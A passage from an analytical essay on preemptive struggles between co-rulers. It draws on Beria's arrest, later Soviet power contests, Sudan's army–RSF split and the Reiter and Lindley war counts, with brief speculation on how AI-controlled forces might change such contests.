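The first of those costs was low partly because some of the plotters wanted Beria gone anyway. Older leaders resented his disrespect, Marshal Georgy Zhukov hated him, and several others thought he had used compromising material against them. The Russian historian Vladimir Naumov argues that the plotters also wanted to silence a man who knew about their own part in Stalin's crimes. They had a strong preemptive motive and may also have had a predatory one, so the arrest does not show that fear alone would have been enough.

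The plotters also depended on people who could have refused. Beria's police did not fight to free him, and Torigian thinks this was probably more because they were reluctant to start a civil war against the army than because they respected the party's rules. An AI-controlled police force with standing orders to rescue its commander might have attacked at once. But a plotter with robots of his own would not have needed a marshal's cooperation.

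### Losers who lived

Soviet leaders who lost later power struggles fared better. In June 1957 Malenkov, Molotov and others tried to remove Khrushchev, but the Central Committee, the larger body above the Presidium, sided with him. Malenkov went to run a power station in Kazakhstan, and Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, he retired on a pension.

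Part of the explanation is that the survivors weakened the police force after Beria's fall. They ordered it to cut 8,704 staff, appointed a general as one of its deputy ministers and stopped it from eavesdropping on leading marshals. In 1954 they turned the political police into a committee, the KGB, to give the party closer control. Torigian thinks the party elite had reason to want a weaker police force after suffering under Stalin.

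Torigian writes that the KGB again played a decisive role in removing Khrushchev, and that the party's rules remained weak at the top. But a loser no longer had a personal army that could later attack the winners, so they could safely let him live.

Sparing the losers may also have made the next struggle less dangerous, because a leader who expects to survive losing must be more certain of an attack before striking first is worthwhile. A Soviet leader who had seen Molotov sent to Mongolia had less reason to strike at the first sign of a plot than one who had seen only Beria's execution. Nobody has shown that the leaders reasoned this way, and they may have spared one another mainly because the losers were harmless.

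Sudan's generals tried to reach the same position in a more dangerous way. The Soviet leaders weakened Beria's force after locking him in a bunker, but Burhan and Hemedti had to agree on the merger while both still commanded their troops. Sparing a defeated rival would also have been riskier in Sudan. Hage Ali and Ali expected that if the army drove Hemedti from Khartoum, he could still raise fighters in Darfur and beyond.

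### The case that such wars hardly ever happen

The political scientist Dan Reiter made the main empirical objection to the theory in 1995. He examined which wars between states had broken out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. According to the Carnegie Council, he found only three: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Accounts differ on whether his study begins in 1815 or covers only the past century.

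Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, reaches a higher count than Reiter, covering both preemptive and preventive wars. He used standard databases of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, of which Reiter's three would be about 4 per cent. Lindley classed a war as preemptive or preventive if a state that was content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His best estimate is 29 per cent, or about 23 wars, with a range from 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. The attackers in these wars had less than half the power of their targets, whereas attackers who wanted to change the existing order were at least twice as strong as theirs. Lindley takes the weaker states' attacks as a sign of desperation.

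The two results are compatible. A preventive war is meant to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Lindley's databases don't record how soon the attacker expected trouble, so he could not separate preventive wars from those started for fear of an imminent attack. If both counts are right, at least twenty of his wars were preventive. Fear of later danger would then have started many more wars than fear of an imminent attack, and Hemedti's objection to a fast merger was a fear of later danger.

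According to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, one reason for Reiter's result is that the advantage of striking first seldom exceeds the costs of war between states. A country usually survives the first day of an attack because it has territory to fall back on and forces the attacker has not reached.

Co-rulers may not have this protection. In the Kremlin, whoever moved first was almost certain to win, and the arrest did the winners very little harm. In Sudan, the two forces were so large and widely spread that no first strike could decide the outcome, and the war that followed looks much more like one between states. Reiter's finding should therefore reassure co-rulers who command large forces in different parts of a country more than those who meet every week in a room that one of them guards. Co-rulers with widely spread AI-controlled forces could lose this relative safety if a single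 cyberattack could disable an entire army.

His method also leaves out much of what co-rulers have to fear. He counted the causes of wars that took place, so his results don't show how likely two frightened rivals are to fight in a particular crisis. The list of 79 wars that Lindley used includes only wars between states with more than a thousand battle casualties. Those rules would exclude Beria's arrest, which took place within one state and hurt hardly anyone. Roessler's data cover removals within governments, but they show only whom a ruler removed, not whether the ruler was afraid.
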